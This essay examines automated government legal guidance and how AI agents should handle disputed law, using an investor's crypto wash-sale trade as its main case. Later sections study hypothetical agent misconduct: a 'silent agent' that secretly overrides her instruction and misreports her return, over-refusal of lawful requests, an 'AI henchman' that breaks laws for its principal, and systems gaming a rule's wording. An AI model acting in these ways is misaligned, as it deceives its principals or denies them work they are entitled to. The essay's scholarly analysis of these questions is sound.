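The IRS has offered its Interactive Tax Assistant (ITA) to the public since 2010. The tool began in 2008 as an internal system for telephone staff, who had been giving callers conflicting answers from printed publications. *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky 2023), a study of automated guidance across the federal government, reports that the public version receives more than 2.5 million visits in a typical year and received over five million in 2020.

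The ITA follows a decision tree, a fixed set of questions in which each answer determines the next, and does not use a language model. A taxpayer picks a topic, such as medical expenses, clicks through the questions and reaches a screen headed "Answers". This works well for matters such as filing deadlines. For harder questions, the result can be what Blank and Osofsky (2025), in *Simplexity*, call "simplexity", where the government explains complicated law in clear and simple terms without simplifying the law itself or drawing attention to the complications.

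Blank and Osofsky give an example in which the ITA's answer is too favourable. A car salesman wants to take an MBA so that he can become a manager at his dealership. He answers questions about his job and the course, and the ITA's answer is that the expenses are deductible. But the IRS has often challenged such deductions, and the courts have allowed some and rejected others. The ITA's questions don't cover his motives for taking the course, which could affect the outcome.

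More basically, the salesman is an employee, and Cauble points out, using a similar example, that employees can no longer deduct these expenses at all. The ITA's answer mentioned this only as an afterthought, below the statement that the expenses were deductible. The disagreement among the courts still matters for self-employed people, who can deduct some education costs.

In another of Blank and Osofsky's examples, the ITA's answer is too harsh. A university offers a swimmer a scholarship on condition that she stays eligible to compete, and it may also ask her to help with fundraising. Her parents reach a question about how much of the scholarship is payment for services she must perform. They choose "All", which seems a sensible reading of the offer letter, and read on the next screen that the money is taxable. But the ITA has no question about whether the university would cancel the scholarship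 if she were unable to take part, for instance because of an injury, and under a 1977 IRS ruling an athletic scholarship is not taxable if the university would not cancel it in that case.

The family may therefore pay tax they do not owe. Cauble explains that if they discover the mistake too late to amend the return, they cannot get more time by showing they relied on the IRS's own tool.

The salesman cannot hold the IRS to its answer either. Blank and Osofsky cite court decisions holding that informal guidance does not change the meaning of statutes and regulations, so he would still owe the tax. If the IRS also imposed a penalty for negligence, he might argue that he had a "reasonable basis" for the deduction, but the regulations list the only sources that can support this defence, and the ITA is not among them. He could also argue that he had acted with reasonable cause and in good faith.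 Cauble says that relying on informal guidance does not automatically establish this but may count as one factor in his favour. The defence failed for one taxpayer, a lawyer who claimed to have relied on the instructions for a tax form. Blank and Osofsky recommend that agencies let people use reasonable reliance on such tools as a defence against penalties, which seems like the minimum protection agencies should offer.

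A taxpayer planning an unusual transaction can get much better protection by paying the IRS for a letter ruling. She describes all the relevant facts, discusses the legal authorities and explains how she thinks the law applies. If the IRS agrees and she carries out the transaction as described, she can generally rely on the ruling. This resembles the hearing that Waldron values, because an official has to consider her account of the law. A user of the ITA can only choose from preset answers, and the IRS doesn't promise to stand by the result.

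### A chatbot that got the law wrong

In October 2023, New York City launched a more flexible tool, a chatbot based on a language model that business owners could ask about city rules in their own words. Colin Lecher of The Markup, an investigative technology news site, reported in March 2024 that some of its answers would have led business owners to break the law. For instance, it gave the impression that landlords could turn away tenants who used housing vouchers and that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. Both are illegal in New York. The city kept the chatbot online, but in January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he planned to shut it down.

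Such mistakes can do serious harm, since an employer who trusts the answer may take money that belongs to his workers. But they are not the kind of interference with judgment that Waldron's account should make us worry about most. The chatbot's answer about tips was like a speed limit sign with the wrong number. A driver who trusts the sign still decides for herself how to drive given the limit she believes is in force, and anyone who knows the real limit can correct her. Similarly, the employer had the wrong information about the law on tips, but that law was settled, so he had no judgment to make about what it required.

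The swimmer's parents were in a similar position. The ITA left out a condition that the IRS had already settled, and the parents could have corrected the mistake if someone had shown them the ruling.

### Leaving things out openly

A simplification is different if the person knows it is one. Blank and Osofsky tested Emma, the US immigration agency's chatbot, with a question from an imaginary permanent resident who wants to spend eight months abroad looking after a sick relative. The answer was that trips of less than a year usually do not affect permanent resident status. This is true, but an absence of more than six months can interfere with a later citizenship application, and the user had to follow a link and read another page to learn that.

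With a plain warning that long trips can affect other immigration rights, the answer would still have been a simplification, but the woman would have known she had more to find out. She could then have decided whether to read further, consult a lawyer or take the risk. In *The Inequity of Informal Guidance*, Blank and Osofsky (2021) consider including warnings and references to the formal law in the IRS's simplified explanations. In their later study, they recommend that agencies also notify users when the law is unsettled.

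### Settling a disputed question for the user

The most troubling case for Waldron is when the law can be read in more than one way and the tool presents one reading as the law. Cauble gives the example of Oliver, who has had a stroke and has trouble breathing. When wildfire smoke fills his city, he follows his doctor's advice and stays somewhere else until the air clears, but sees no doctors there. The question is whether he can deduct the cost of the trip as a medical expense.

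Cauble considers the answer somewhat uncertain under existing case law. But the IRS's publication on medical expenses allows a deduction for a trip to another city only if its main purpose is to receive medical services, and it rules out trips for a general improvement in health, even on a doctor's advice. One of the ITA's questions is whether the trip was "primarily for, and essential to, receiving qualified medical care". This is the disputed legal question, though it looks like one about Oliver's travel plans. If he clicks "No", he gets a definite answer that he cannot deduct the expense.

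Cauble gave two groups of non-experts a case like Oliver's. Of the 176 people who read the publication, 77% concluded that the taxpayer could not deduct the trip. Of the 174 who worked through the ITA's questions, 53% did. Both groups had the same law and facts, so the difference came from how the IRS had presented the law. Neither group learned that the legal question was unsettled.

Unlike a simple error, this deprives Oliver of the chance to argue for his own reading of the law. He might have thought that escaping the smoke was as much a treatment for his lungs as an inhaler, claimed the deduction, and made that argument if the IRS objected. Instead, he takes the IRS's reading of the law for information, applies it to himself, and leaves the trip off his return, believing that he has obeyed the law. Because he never claims the deduction, there is no dispute and no hearing.

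An undisclosed choice can do similar damage when it favours the taxpayer. If the ITA assures a self-employed consultant that she can deduct the cost of her MBA, she might discover only at an audit that courts have disagreed about such courses. She would then have to defend a judgment she did not know she had made. Some of those decisions might have given her the "reasonable basis" that the ITA's answer could not, but the ITA did not mention them.

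To correct an error, a person needs the right information. If a simplification is disclosed, she already knows she may need to look further. But Oliver would have to discover that there was a decision to make, and nothing on the screen gives him reason to suspect it. So only an undisclosed choice between contested readings replaces a person's judgment while seeming to inform it.

It is also harder for the agency to notice. Cauble quotes Blank and Osofsky's report that officials frequently called their tools highly effective because the answers matched the agency's own summaries of the law. That is a good test for errors, but the agency can't use it to discover that it has left out someone else's reading of the law.

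People can also disagree about a law's purpose. One of Emma's answers was that the government created visas for the fiancés of US citizens "to speed up the immigration process". Blank and Osofsky point out that the answer included no source for this. A federal appeals court had described the purpose differently, as letting people enter the country temporarily while they waited for permanent visas, which can take months or years. Blank and Osofsky think the simplification was fairly harmless. I would worry more about it in a dispute, where a person might base her argument on a purpose that the court did not recognise.

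The IRS is entitled to its own view of what counts as medical care, and it could reasonably publish that view while stating that it is the agency's position and that the courts have not settled the question. Most users would probably follow the IRS anyway, and someone who wants only a safe answer can choose to accept one without giving up her judgment. But a few might claim the deduction, and one of their cases might settle the law. If everyone in Oliver's position accepts the answer on the screen, no court will have to decide whether it is right. McBride, in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, calls legal tools "engines of influence" because they shape what people expect the law to be, and so what they do.

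But disclosure has drawbacks. Lawyers can argue about almost anything, and a tool that mentioned every doubt would be as hard to use as the tax code. Cauble also found that extra detail sometimes led people to the wrong conclusion, because they thought an irrelevant condition applied to them. A sensible compromise would be to mention a disagreement when courts have reached different results on similar facts, as they have with MBAs, or when the agency's answer goes further than the case law.

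A chatbot based on a language model could handle Oliver's question better than a decision tree. He could describe the stroke, the smoke and his doctor's advice, and ask for the best argument on each side. But he probably wouldn't ask for both sides unless he already suspected there were two, so the chatbot's first answer would need to mention the disagreement.

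## A tax-loss sale: an AI agent acts on its own reading of a statute's purpose

A tax tool that misreads the law does no harm until somebody acts on its answer. But an AI agent can both carry out a transaction and prepare the tax return, so it can act on its own reading before its principal, the person it acts for, knows the law was in doubt.

Suppose in December 2026 an investor owns one coin of a cryptocurrency that works like bitcoin and carries no share in any business. She bought it several years ago for $50,000, and it is now worth $30,000. She expects the price to recover and wants to keep the coin. She has also made $20,000 on other investments this year, on which she owes tax at 15%. She tells her AI agent to sell the coin, buy it back at once, and set the $20,000 loss against those gains.

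If the loss counts, she saves $3,000 this year. But the repurchase lowers the coin's cost for tax purposes from $50,000 to $30,000, so if she later sells it for $60,000, her taxable gain will be $30,000 instead of $10,000.

| What she does | Tax this year on her other gains | Tax when she sells the coin for $60,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the coin | $3,000 | $1,500 | $4,500 |
| Sells and rebuys, and the loss counts now | $0 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
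| Sells and rebuys, and the law postpones the loss | $3,000 | $1,500 | $4,500 |

The total is the same in every row, so her only gain is paying the tax later. At 5% a year, $3,000 kept for five years earns about $830. The saving becomes permanent if she dies owning the coin, because her heirs' taxable gain is measured from its value on that date and nobody pays the later tax. The plan can also increase her tax. Buying the coin back starts a new holding period, and if she sells at a gain within a year, she pays the higher rates for ordinary income. At 24%, the tax on a $30,000 gain would be $7,200.

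### Stock, securities and coins

The plan would fail with shares. Section 1091 of the US tax code, known as the wash-sale rule, denies an immediate deduction for a loss on "stock or securities" if the seller acquires substantially identical ones within 30 days before or after the sale. JCT (2026), a description of several crypto tax bills by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, explains that the loss is then added to the cost of the replacement shares. The last row of the table shows the result.

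The law is not completely settled on whether a coin counts as a security for this purpose. JCT reports that section 1091 does not expressly cover digital assets and that the IRS has issued no guidance on the question. Under IRS rulings from the 1970s, the rule does not apply to foreign currency and commodities, and a coin like bitcoin is more like them than like a share.

Congress may soon change this. On 16 September, the House Ways and Means Committee voted 38 to 5 to advance the Digital Asset Tax Certainty Act, which would extend the wash-sale rule to traded digital assets (PYMNTS, *House Committee Advances First-Ever Crypto Tax Bill*, 2026). By 20 November, House leaders had not scheduled a vote of the full House (CoinLab, *Horsford*, 2026). *A Senate Bill Would Make Small Stablecoin Purchases Tax-Free* (Daodu, 2026) describes a Senate proposal that would close the same gap. Until one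 of these bills becomes law, the letter of section 1091 favours the investor.

People disagree about the statute's spirit. A summary from the office of Rep. Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat who helped develop the legislation, calls crypto wash sales a "fake-loss loophole", since the seller ends up in the same financial position but with a tax benefit. The summary exaggerates when it describes the practice as already illegal for stocks, because a shareholder may sell and rebuy whenever she likes and only has to wait for her deduction.

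Coin Center, a cryptocurrency lobbying group, published the opposing view. In *The Wash-Sale Rule Would Break Crypto Tax Compliance*, Sutherland (2026) argues that Congress wrote the rule in 1921 to address a narrow problem among securities investors and has never extended it to gold, cattle or euros. On this view, the rule's omission of cryptocurrency, like its omission of those other assets, is not a loophole.

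Sutherland's history does little to help this investor. He says the rule targets a paired sale and repurchase that leaves someone economically unchanged except for a paper loss, which is what she has asked for. His argument is stronger for his example of Alice, who automatically buys a tenth of a bitcoin on the first of every month. On 31 January she sells a whole bitcoin at an $8,000 loss. Three of her monthly purchases fall within the 61-day window, so the rule would postpone $2,400 of the loss, although nobody would call her sale a sham.

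An agent trying to follow the spirit of section 1091 would therefore have to choose between the 30-day test, which covers Alice's sale, and the idea behind the test, which does not. It would also have to settle details like those in H.R. 9172, a bill that JCT describes. The bill exempts certain coins pegged to the dollar, ignores coins that people receive for helping to validate transactions, and would apply to sales made after 8 June 2026, the day it was introduced. Nobody could work out these details from the purpose of a 1921 statute, so legislators have to choose them, and they are still doing so.

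Even the people who most want the rule to cover coins are asking Congress to extend it. *Testimony of Michael Kaercher* (Kaercher, 2026) cites his earlier work for the Tax Law Center, including a 2023 paper that urged Congress to do this. JCT preliminarily estimates that H.R. 9172, which also tightens a related rule, would raise about $2.1 billion by 2036. The bill could hardly raise that much unless investors were already claiming such losses and mostly keeping the deductions.

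### Gregory v. Helvering

Still, the investor can't be sure of her deduction just because the wording of section 1091 favours her. American courts have limited literal readings of the tax code since at least the Supreme Court's 1935 decision in Gregory v. Helvering.

Evelyn Gregory owned all of a company that held 1,000 shares in another business. If her company had handed her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, on 18 September 1928 she created the Averill Corporation. Three days later her company transferred the shares to Averill, and on 24 September she dissolved Averill, took the shares and sold them for about $133,000. The tax code exempted shares distributed in a corporate "reorganization", and each of her steps fitted the code's definition.

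The Board of Tax Appeals ruled for Gregory, reasoning that judges should take such a carefully drafted statute literally. The federal appeals court reversed in an opinion by Judge Learned Hand, and the Supreme Court agreed with him. Both courts ruled against her because Congress had been writing about the reorganisation of businesses, and Averill had no business and lasted six days. Neither court objected to her motive, and Hand wrote that nobody has even a "patriotic duty to increase one's taxes".

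Congress put a version of this principle, the economic substance rule, into the tax code in 2010. Where the rule is relevant, a transaction must change the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way" apart from its tax effects, and she must have a "substantial purpose" other than saving tax. If she fails either test, she loses the tax benefit and owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if she did not disclose the relevant facts. On $3,000 of unpaid tax, the penalty is $600 or $1,200. She owes it even if she relied on an adviser in good faith.

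An investor who sells a coin and buys it back seconds later seems to fail both tests. The accounting firm RSM (2025) gives a similar but milder warning. It says that the IRS cannot automatically disallow a crypto loss because of a quick repurchase, but that the transaction must be complete and the loss genuine.

She has arguments too. Congress limited its rule on quick repurchases to stock and securities, which suggests that it left other repurchases alone. In Cottage Savings v. Commissioner (1991), the Supreme Court let a savings association deduct a loss of about $2.4 million after it swapped mortgages for others so similar that its regulator did not require it to record a loss. But the mortgages it received had different borrowers and were secured by different houses, whereas her new coin is the same as the old one. A competent adviser would probably tell her that the wash-sale rule does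 not apply but that the economic substance rule is a real danger.

Courts apply these limits after hearing the taxpayer, so an AI agent that refuses to recognise the loss is not just applying the law as courts do. Gregory filed her return on her own reading, won before one tribunal and lost before two others, which explained why. If the IRS rejected the investor's deduction, she could take the dispute to the US Tax Court without paying the extra tax first, but she can't do that if her agent never claims the deduction.

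In practice, this hearing would probably never happen. The IRS examines fewer than one in a hundred individual returns, so if the agent claimed the loss, most likely no official would consider whether she was entitled to it. The agent would then be the last to check her reading of the law, so it has good reason to check carefully. She can reduce the problem by attaching a form that discloses her position to the IRS. An official may still not read it, but she will have put the question to someone with authority to answer it, and disclosure also removes the risk of the higher penalty.

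### Four ways to handle the order

Four agents might respond to the investor's order in different ways. The first explains the risks and, when she confirms, does as she asked. The second tells her it will not take part and hands the task back. The third suggests she sell now but wait 31 days before rebuying. The fourth sells and rebuys as instructed, decides that the wash-sale rule must be meant to cover coins, and enters the loss as zero on her return without telling her.

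Waldron's four features of legal practice (self-application, standards, hearings and argument) clearly distinguish the silent agent from the rest. The economic substance rule is the standard here, since words like "meaningful" and "substantial" call for judgment.

| Agent | Self-application | Judgment under a standard | Hearing | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns, then complies | She decides whether to claim the loss | She decides whether the trade has enough substance | Open to her if the IRS objects | She can rely on the words "stock or securities" |
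| Declines openly | She decides, but has to act without its help | Still hers | Open to her if she goes ahead | Still hers, unless the agent passes off its refusal as settled law |
| Proposes a delay | She chooses between two plans | Better informed, since she learns what would add substance | Open to her on either plan | Still hers |
| Silently omits the loss | The agent decides | The agent judges | None, because there is no claim to dispute | Nobody makes her argument |

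An agent that complies serves the investor well only if its warning is more specific than "This may have tax consequences." She needs to know that she stands to save $3,000 for a few years, that she could owe a penalty of up to $1,200 as well as the tax, and that a new holding period begins. She also needs to know about the bills in Congress, because if legislators kept the starting date in H.R. 9172, a law enacted after she sold would deny her deduction. Many people will click past even a good warning, but the investor asked for this particular trade and has some reason to read about it.

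An open refusal respects her judgment as long as she can still act on it. If the agent refuses at eleven at night on 31 December, she might have no time to make the sale herself, and the loss would fall into the next tax year. The agent should therefore refuse when she gives the order. It should also describe the refusal accurately, because if it tells her that the law forbids the trade, she will probably give up, as Oliver did with the cost of his trip.

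If one agent refuses the sale, the investor can go to a competitor. The problem is harder if a few companies supply nearly every agent and all of them refuse, because they will have extended the wash-sale rule to coins for most ordinary investors while Congress is still debating whether to do so. A rich investor could still pay a human broker and claim the loss. The openness of each refusal would then be much less reassuring, although investors would still know whom to complain about.

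Waiting would strengthen her legal position, because for a month she really would not own the coin. But if the price rises by 10% in that time, she will pay an extra $3,000 to buy the coin back, as much as she saved in tax. Whether to run that risk depends on how she expects the price to move and how much she minds an argument with the IRS, and an agent has no special insight into how much she minds. An agent gives her useful advice if it proposes the delay and accepts her answer, but it gambles with her money if it sells the coin and waits a month to rebuy it without asking her.

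The silent agent can cause further harm whichever cost it records for the new coin. If it records $50,000, as the wash-sale rule would require for shares, it relies on an adjustment that the statute provides only for stock and securities. If the letter governs, the coin's cost is $30,000, and her later return will understate her gain by $20,000. If the agent instead records $30,000, she pays $3,000 now and $4,500 later, which is $3,000 more than the total in any row of the earlier table. She can usually correct a return within three years, but only if she learns of the error. If the agent leaves the sale off the return, the IRS may still learn of it, because, JCT notes, crypto brokers have generally had to report sale proceeds since January 2025.

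### Is the silent agent's error an insult?

Suppose the silent agent kept such careful records that the investor lost only the use of $3,000 for five years. A defender could say that the agent spared her a possible penalty and the worry of an audit, cost her perhaps $830, and stopped a transaction that many members of Congress regard as abuse. Nobody humiliated her, so on Etinson's account of dignity it is not obvious that anyone violated hers.

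In the Tanner Lectures, Waldron points out that a judge's dignity has protections against insult, such as the offence of contempt of court, but that the status of a judge also consists of a role, powers and responsibilities. A clerk who thinks that a judge has misread a statute might quietly change her order before sending it out. Even if he is polite, well-meaning and right about the statute, and has not held the judge in contempt in any ordinary sense, he has used a power that belongs to her.

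The investor's power is much smaller. She may decide how to report her own affairs, and the government may then disagree. But JCT observes that the American income tax relies on taxpayers to report what they owe, so the system does use this small power. She also signs the return under penalty of perjury and answers for it afterwards. If the agent acts without telling her, it makes the reporting decision for her while she remains responsible for the return.

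This is a reason to object to silence even when the agent is right about the statute, but it does not show that the agent must comply. On Waldron's account, the silent agent acts wrongly, but the account hardly helps to choose among the other three agents, since the investor keeps her judgment with each. That choice depends more on how bad the tax avoidance is and how easily she can get help elsewhere.

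### What agents owe their principals

We can condemn the silent agent without a theory of dignity. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit, obey her lawful instructions, and make reasonable efforts to tell her facts she would want to know. An employee who secretly dropped a deduction his employer had told him to claim would probably break all three duties. He could instead refuse the order if it was illegal, and he could usually resign.

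The Restatement also allows purposive reading, but the agent is supposed to interpret the principal's instruction. If the investor says "sell on this exchange and rebuy" and the exchange is offline, her agent may reasonably ask what she was trying to achieve and perhaps use another. The silent agent instead asks what Congress was trying to achieve and uses the answer to override her, even though her own purpose was clear.

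Whether the agent met its duty of loyalty also depends on why it departed from the investor's order. A company that supplies AI agents might train them to avoid disputed deductions because it fears bad publicity or trouble with the IRS. The agent would then be putting the company's interests ahead of the investor's while seeming to be scrupulous about the law. If the company announced this policy, she could choose another company's agent.

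These duties fit AI agents imperfectly. According to the Restatement, a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense and is only a tool that someone uses. The company behind it may owe the investor duties under a contract, but the terms may exclude most of them. The duty to obey lawful instructions also doesn't settle what to do when the lawfulness of a deduction is in dispute. Human tax preparers have a more specific rule, under which they risk a penalty if a return they prepare takes a position that lacks "substantial authority", unless the position has at least a "reasonable basis" and the return discloses it. So a cautious accountant might well insist on disclosure or turn the investor away, and an AI agent that openly did the same would hardly be overstepping.

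### Leaving it to the accountant

So far the investor has given a precise order. Many people would rather tell an accountant, "You deal with it," and never hear about section 1091. If an AI agent handles a deduction for such a person, it's not clear that the agent has taken anything from her.

American law treats this sort of reliance as sensible. In United States v. Boyle (1985), an executor had left an estate's tax return to his lawyer, who filed it three months late. The Supreme Court upheld the penalty because anybody can understand a deadline and check that someone has met it. But the court distinguished relying on a lawyer to meet a deadline from relying on advice about tax law, such as whether a tax is due. Most people cannot detect an error in such advice, and requiring them to second-guess it would defeat the point of seeking it.

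A person can therefore apply the law to herself by choosing who will work out the answer. She might tell her agent never to claim a loss that the IRS could dispute. If it then left out the $20,000 loss, it would be following her decision about how much risk to take, even without asking her about this particular coin. Leaving out the same loss because of its own reading of the statute's purpose would substitute its judgment for hers.

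This works only if her consent is real. A sentence deep in the terms of service allowing the agent to "optimise for compliance" would not tell her that she was giving up deductions she might be entitled to. A plain choice between a cautious setting and a bolder one would tell her, as would a list of the disputed items the agent had left out, shown before she signs. She might never read the list, just as an accountant's clients often don't read the covering letter, but she could read it and change her instructions the next year.

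Delegation may soon be unavoidable in this area. Sutherland argues that people could comply with a wash-sale rule for coins only by using software with access to every account and digital wallet they own, because a purchase in one could postpone the deduction for a loss in another. He opposes the law on these grounds, so he has reason to stress the difficulty. But if he is even roughly right, Congress would be enacting a rule that active traders could not apply to themselves without software. They could still decide which coins to sell and when, and could dispute the result, but they would have to trust the software's arithmetic, as most people already do with long tax calculations.

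### Whose voice is on the return?

A tax return is a statement to the government, so Luban's idea of the lawyer as the client's mouthpiece bears on whoever prepares it. Luban set out that idea in *Lawyers as Upholders of Human Dignity (When They Aren't Busy Assaulting It)*. As the title suggests, lawyers can also assault human dignity, and one way they can do so is by speaking in a client's name without saying what the client wants to say.

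The Supreme Court considered an extreme example in McCoy v. Louisiana (2018). Robert McCoy, on trial for three murders, insisted he had been in another state at the time. His lawyer thought the evidence was overwhelming and told the jury that McCoy was the killer, hoping candour would save him from a death sentence. The jury sentenced him to death anyway. The court ordered a new trial, holding that a lawyer may manage the case but the client decides whether to maintain his innocence.

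McCoy's lawyer had told him the plan beforehand, and McCoy had objected, so openness alone is not enough. If the investor's agent announced that it would enter the loss as zero and then did so over her objection, it would be more honest than the silent agent but would still file its own position under her name. The agent that declines avoids this by leaving her free to file the return she wants.

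In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), Luban criticised the idea that a lawyer may pursue any lawful aim of a client without moral responsibility for it. He wanted lawyers to argue with clients about whether their plans were right, and sometimes to refuse. He also thought that the usual excuse for one-sided advocacy, that the other side has a lawyer and a judge will decide, works best in criminal defence. It works badly for tax planning, where no one is present to represent the government. On this view, an agent that told the investor her plan was legal but rather shabby would be treating her as someone who can respond to reasons. It should stop saying so once she has heard the argument and made up her mind.

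### When the principal is a company

Many principals of AI agents will be companies. A company cannot be humiliated, has no life to plan, and does not hold the rank that Waldron thinks everyone now shares. If the objection to substitution is that it fails to respect dignity, it seems not to apply when a corporate treasurer's agent leaves out the loss.

Waldron (2009) considers a parallel question in *Are Sovereigns Entitled to the Benefit of the International Rule of Law?* He asks whether a national government can claim from international law the protections that a citizen claims from national law, such as clear rules laid down in advance. He argues that it is not entitled to them in the same way, because the rule of law exists ultimately for the sake of human beings, and a state in the international system is more like an official with responsibilities to people than a private citizen.

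The paper describes a case that shows why this matters, though Waldron uses it to make a different point. Texas authorities arrested José Medellín, a Mexican national, for murder in 1993 and denied him the consular help that a treaty required. The International Court of Justice ordered the United States to have his conviction and others reviewed, but the US Supreme Court held that the federal government could not make Texas comply. Someone who thinks of the United States as a free agent entitled to the narrowest reading of its obligations may forget that they were supposed to benefit a man on death row.

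Unlike states, companies don't make treaties, and a government can fine or dissolve them, so they need published rules and fair hearings for practical reasons. But part of Waldron's argument about states also applies to companies. A company's freedom to apply the law for itself matters because of what that freedom does for people, including the company's owners, its staff and those it deals with. Luban similarly argued in *Lawyers and Justice* that the legal confidentiality an individual client can claim on grounds of dignity does not extend to an organisation.

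The size of the company therefore matters. A woman who runs a bakery through a company she owns makes its tax decisions herself, and an agent that secretly overrode them would be overriding her. In a multinational, the decision might pass through a tax department, an outside law firm and a committee. An agent that secretly changed the result would still betray its principal and might mislead shareholders, and the tax director could fairly resent having signed something she had not decided. But it would be a stretch to say the corporation had lost the standing of a judge in its own affairs.

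Who bears the cost of the company's reading matters even more. When the investor or the bakery postpones a tax payment, the cost is spread thinly over everybody. When an employer reads a law on tips or overtime as narrowly as the words allow, the cost falls on particular workers, who have the dignity that their employer lacks. An agent has a stronger reason to decline that work than to decline the investor's sale, and a company with a legal department can survive the refusal. The agent should still refuse openly. If it secretly paid the overtime instead, the workers would get their money, but the company would have no chance to dispute the debt, and no court would decide what the law requires of that company or other employers.

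## The proposal to build AI agents that follow the law

An employer might read overtime law as narrowly as its words allow, or it might ignore the law and tell its AI agent to underpay people whenever they are unlikely to notice. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse such orders, at least in high-stakes work.

### What the agent would refuse

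The proposed agent is loyal to its principal within the limits of the law. It refuses illegal orders and avoids illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. If a café owner asks it to bring in more customers by Friday, it can buy advertisements but can't post fraudulent reviews.

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this agent with an "AI henchman", which treats the law only as a source of risk to its principal. A henchman may obey many laws, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being searched, but it will break any law when the expected benefit to its principal is large enough. Human accomplices sometimes refuse, or testify against their boss in exchange for a lighter sentence, but an AI henchman has no prison sentence to fear.

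O'Keefe and colleagues are most concerned about AI agents in government. In one of their examples, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, he may have nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person and the state may be immune. They therefore want agents to pass a test of law-following before doing sensitive government work. They are undecided about private agents, and warn that a badly designed approval scheme could seriously restrict innovation and personal liberty.

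They also leave open which laws the agents would have to follow. The core would include central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. They think it is far more important for an agent to refrain from murder than from jaywalking, and that obeying every law might be too burdensome. Most arguments about tax deductions would presumably fall outside this core, although tax fraud would not.

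### How sure the agent must be

O'Keefe and colleagues do not say how likely an action must be to break the law before an agent should refuse it. They ask when an agent should be able to do something it predicts may be unlawful, and answer "probably not 'never'". It can be hard to predict how a law applies, and they think legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

The probability of illegality at which an agent refuses a request makes a great difference. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests, each with a 20% chance of being illegal. If it refuses whenever the chance is above 10%, it will prevent about 200 illegal acts and about 800 lawful ones. If it refuses only when the chance is above 50%, it will prevent none of them. The lower threshold is clearly better if the illegal acts are killings, and the higher one is better if they are parking offences, so no single threshold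 could suit every law.

The agent also needs a way to estimate the chance. It could rely on its own legal reasoning, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide. American federal judges do something similar when they must apply state law that the state's courts have not settled. A judge making such a prediction must not consider that a member of the state's highest court is easily bribed. Likewise, an agent should not count an action as legal just because it could hide the evidence or talk the president into a pardon.

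Predicting what courts will decide has limits. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that some rules binding the executive branch will probably never come before a court. Private disputes raise another difficulty. If every agent had declined to argue for a result it expected a court to reject, courts would never have heard some of the arguments that changed their minds, as in the case that Elmer Palmer's aunts won after losing twice.

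An agent could also predict the wrong thing. Suppose it thinks a court would probably disallow the investor's loss on her coin. Claiming the loss would not necessarily break the law, since tax preparers can properly file some disclosed positions that a court later rejects. The agent should ask whether the law lets her make the claim, which is a different question from whether she would win.

### Why law rather than moral values

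AI researchers often distinguish between making a system do what its principal intends and making it respect moral limits that the principal cannot override. O'Keefe and colleagues think the first is not enough, since some principals have bad intentions, but they are wary of letting companies choose the moral limits. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and refused to depict a white couple while depicting couples of other races. Many people concluded that Google had built its employees' politics into the product.

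O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a more legitimate constraint because elected representatives enact it and independent judges interpret it. Law is also usually more precise than a moral maxim, people largely agree on where to find it, and courts can settle disputes about it. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that law should be the only constraint on an agent beyond its principal's intentions, or that agents should never reason about morality.

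Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey a wider field that includes this proposal, the use of lawyers' methods of interpretation to guide an AI system's decisions, and the borrowing of legal structures such as the duties an agent owes a principal. They describe compliance with law as a lower bound for safe and ethical AI. In their view, a robustly aligned system would refuse to comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, which requires some moral judgment. But they warn that systems which choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law.

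The argument from legitimacy is convincing for clear laws. A company that trains its agents to refuse to commit extortion is not imposing its own politics. But when people dispute what a law is for, the agent's answer will depend partly on how the company trained it. If the agent decides that the wash-sale rule must cover cryptocurrency while Congress is still debating the question, it is applying the company's values as if they were law.

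### Textualist or purposivist?

*Law-Following AI* takes no position on whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. The phrase "spirit of the law" appears in a footnote that quotes other writers on adapting laws that depend on a person's state of mind. Loopholes come up in another quotation, about people who care only whether the law will punish them. O'Keefe and colleagues come closest to the question when they say that we need a way to tell whether an agent is making a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation of the law or just rationalising. Either a literal or a purposive reading could pass that test.

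More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge, England, in August 2025. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask whether the agent should be "a textualist or a purposivist". A textualist interprets a statute by the plain meaning of its words, while a purposivist gives weight to what the statute is meant to achieve. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues do not choose between the two, but they point out that legal rules often divide benefits between groups, such as consumers and corporations, and that building one method of interpretation into agents would apply its trade-offs automatically and on a large scale.

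A purposivist agent is not always stricter than a textualist one. If each were driving a badly injured passenger to hospital, the purposivist might exceed the speed limit while the textualist might keep to it. A textualist must also consider purposes when the statute sets a standard, such as a "reasonable" speed.

The workshop report argues that agents should probably not comply perfectly, at least with many laws. If automated monitoring replaced selective enforcement of European data-protection law across the internet, for example, rules that regulators rarely enforce would be applied routinely, even where legislators never intended them to apply so aggressively. Too much caution can also be dangerous. An autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to fire at a lawful target may endanger the soldiers who depend on it.

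The report also mentions a risk that bears on equal rank. A model might learn from its training data that men commit more violent crimes than women, and refuse a man's request that it would have accepted from a woman. Without being told to, it would be giving one person's word less credit than another's because of the group he belongs to.

Kolt and colleagues treat the method of interpretation as a choice designers must make. They also worry that a system might learn to obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. One remedy they discuss is for systems to accept law as a standard for their conduct, not merely as a set of penalties to avoid. They also suggest adapting two restraints from legal practice: the ban on lawyers making frivolous claims and the rule that judges should not read statutes in absurd ways.

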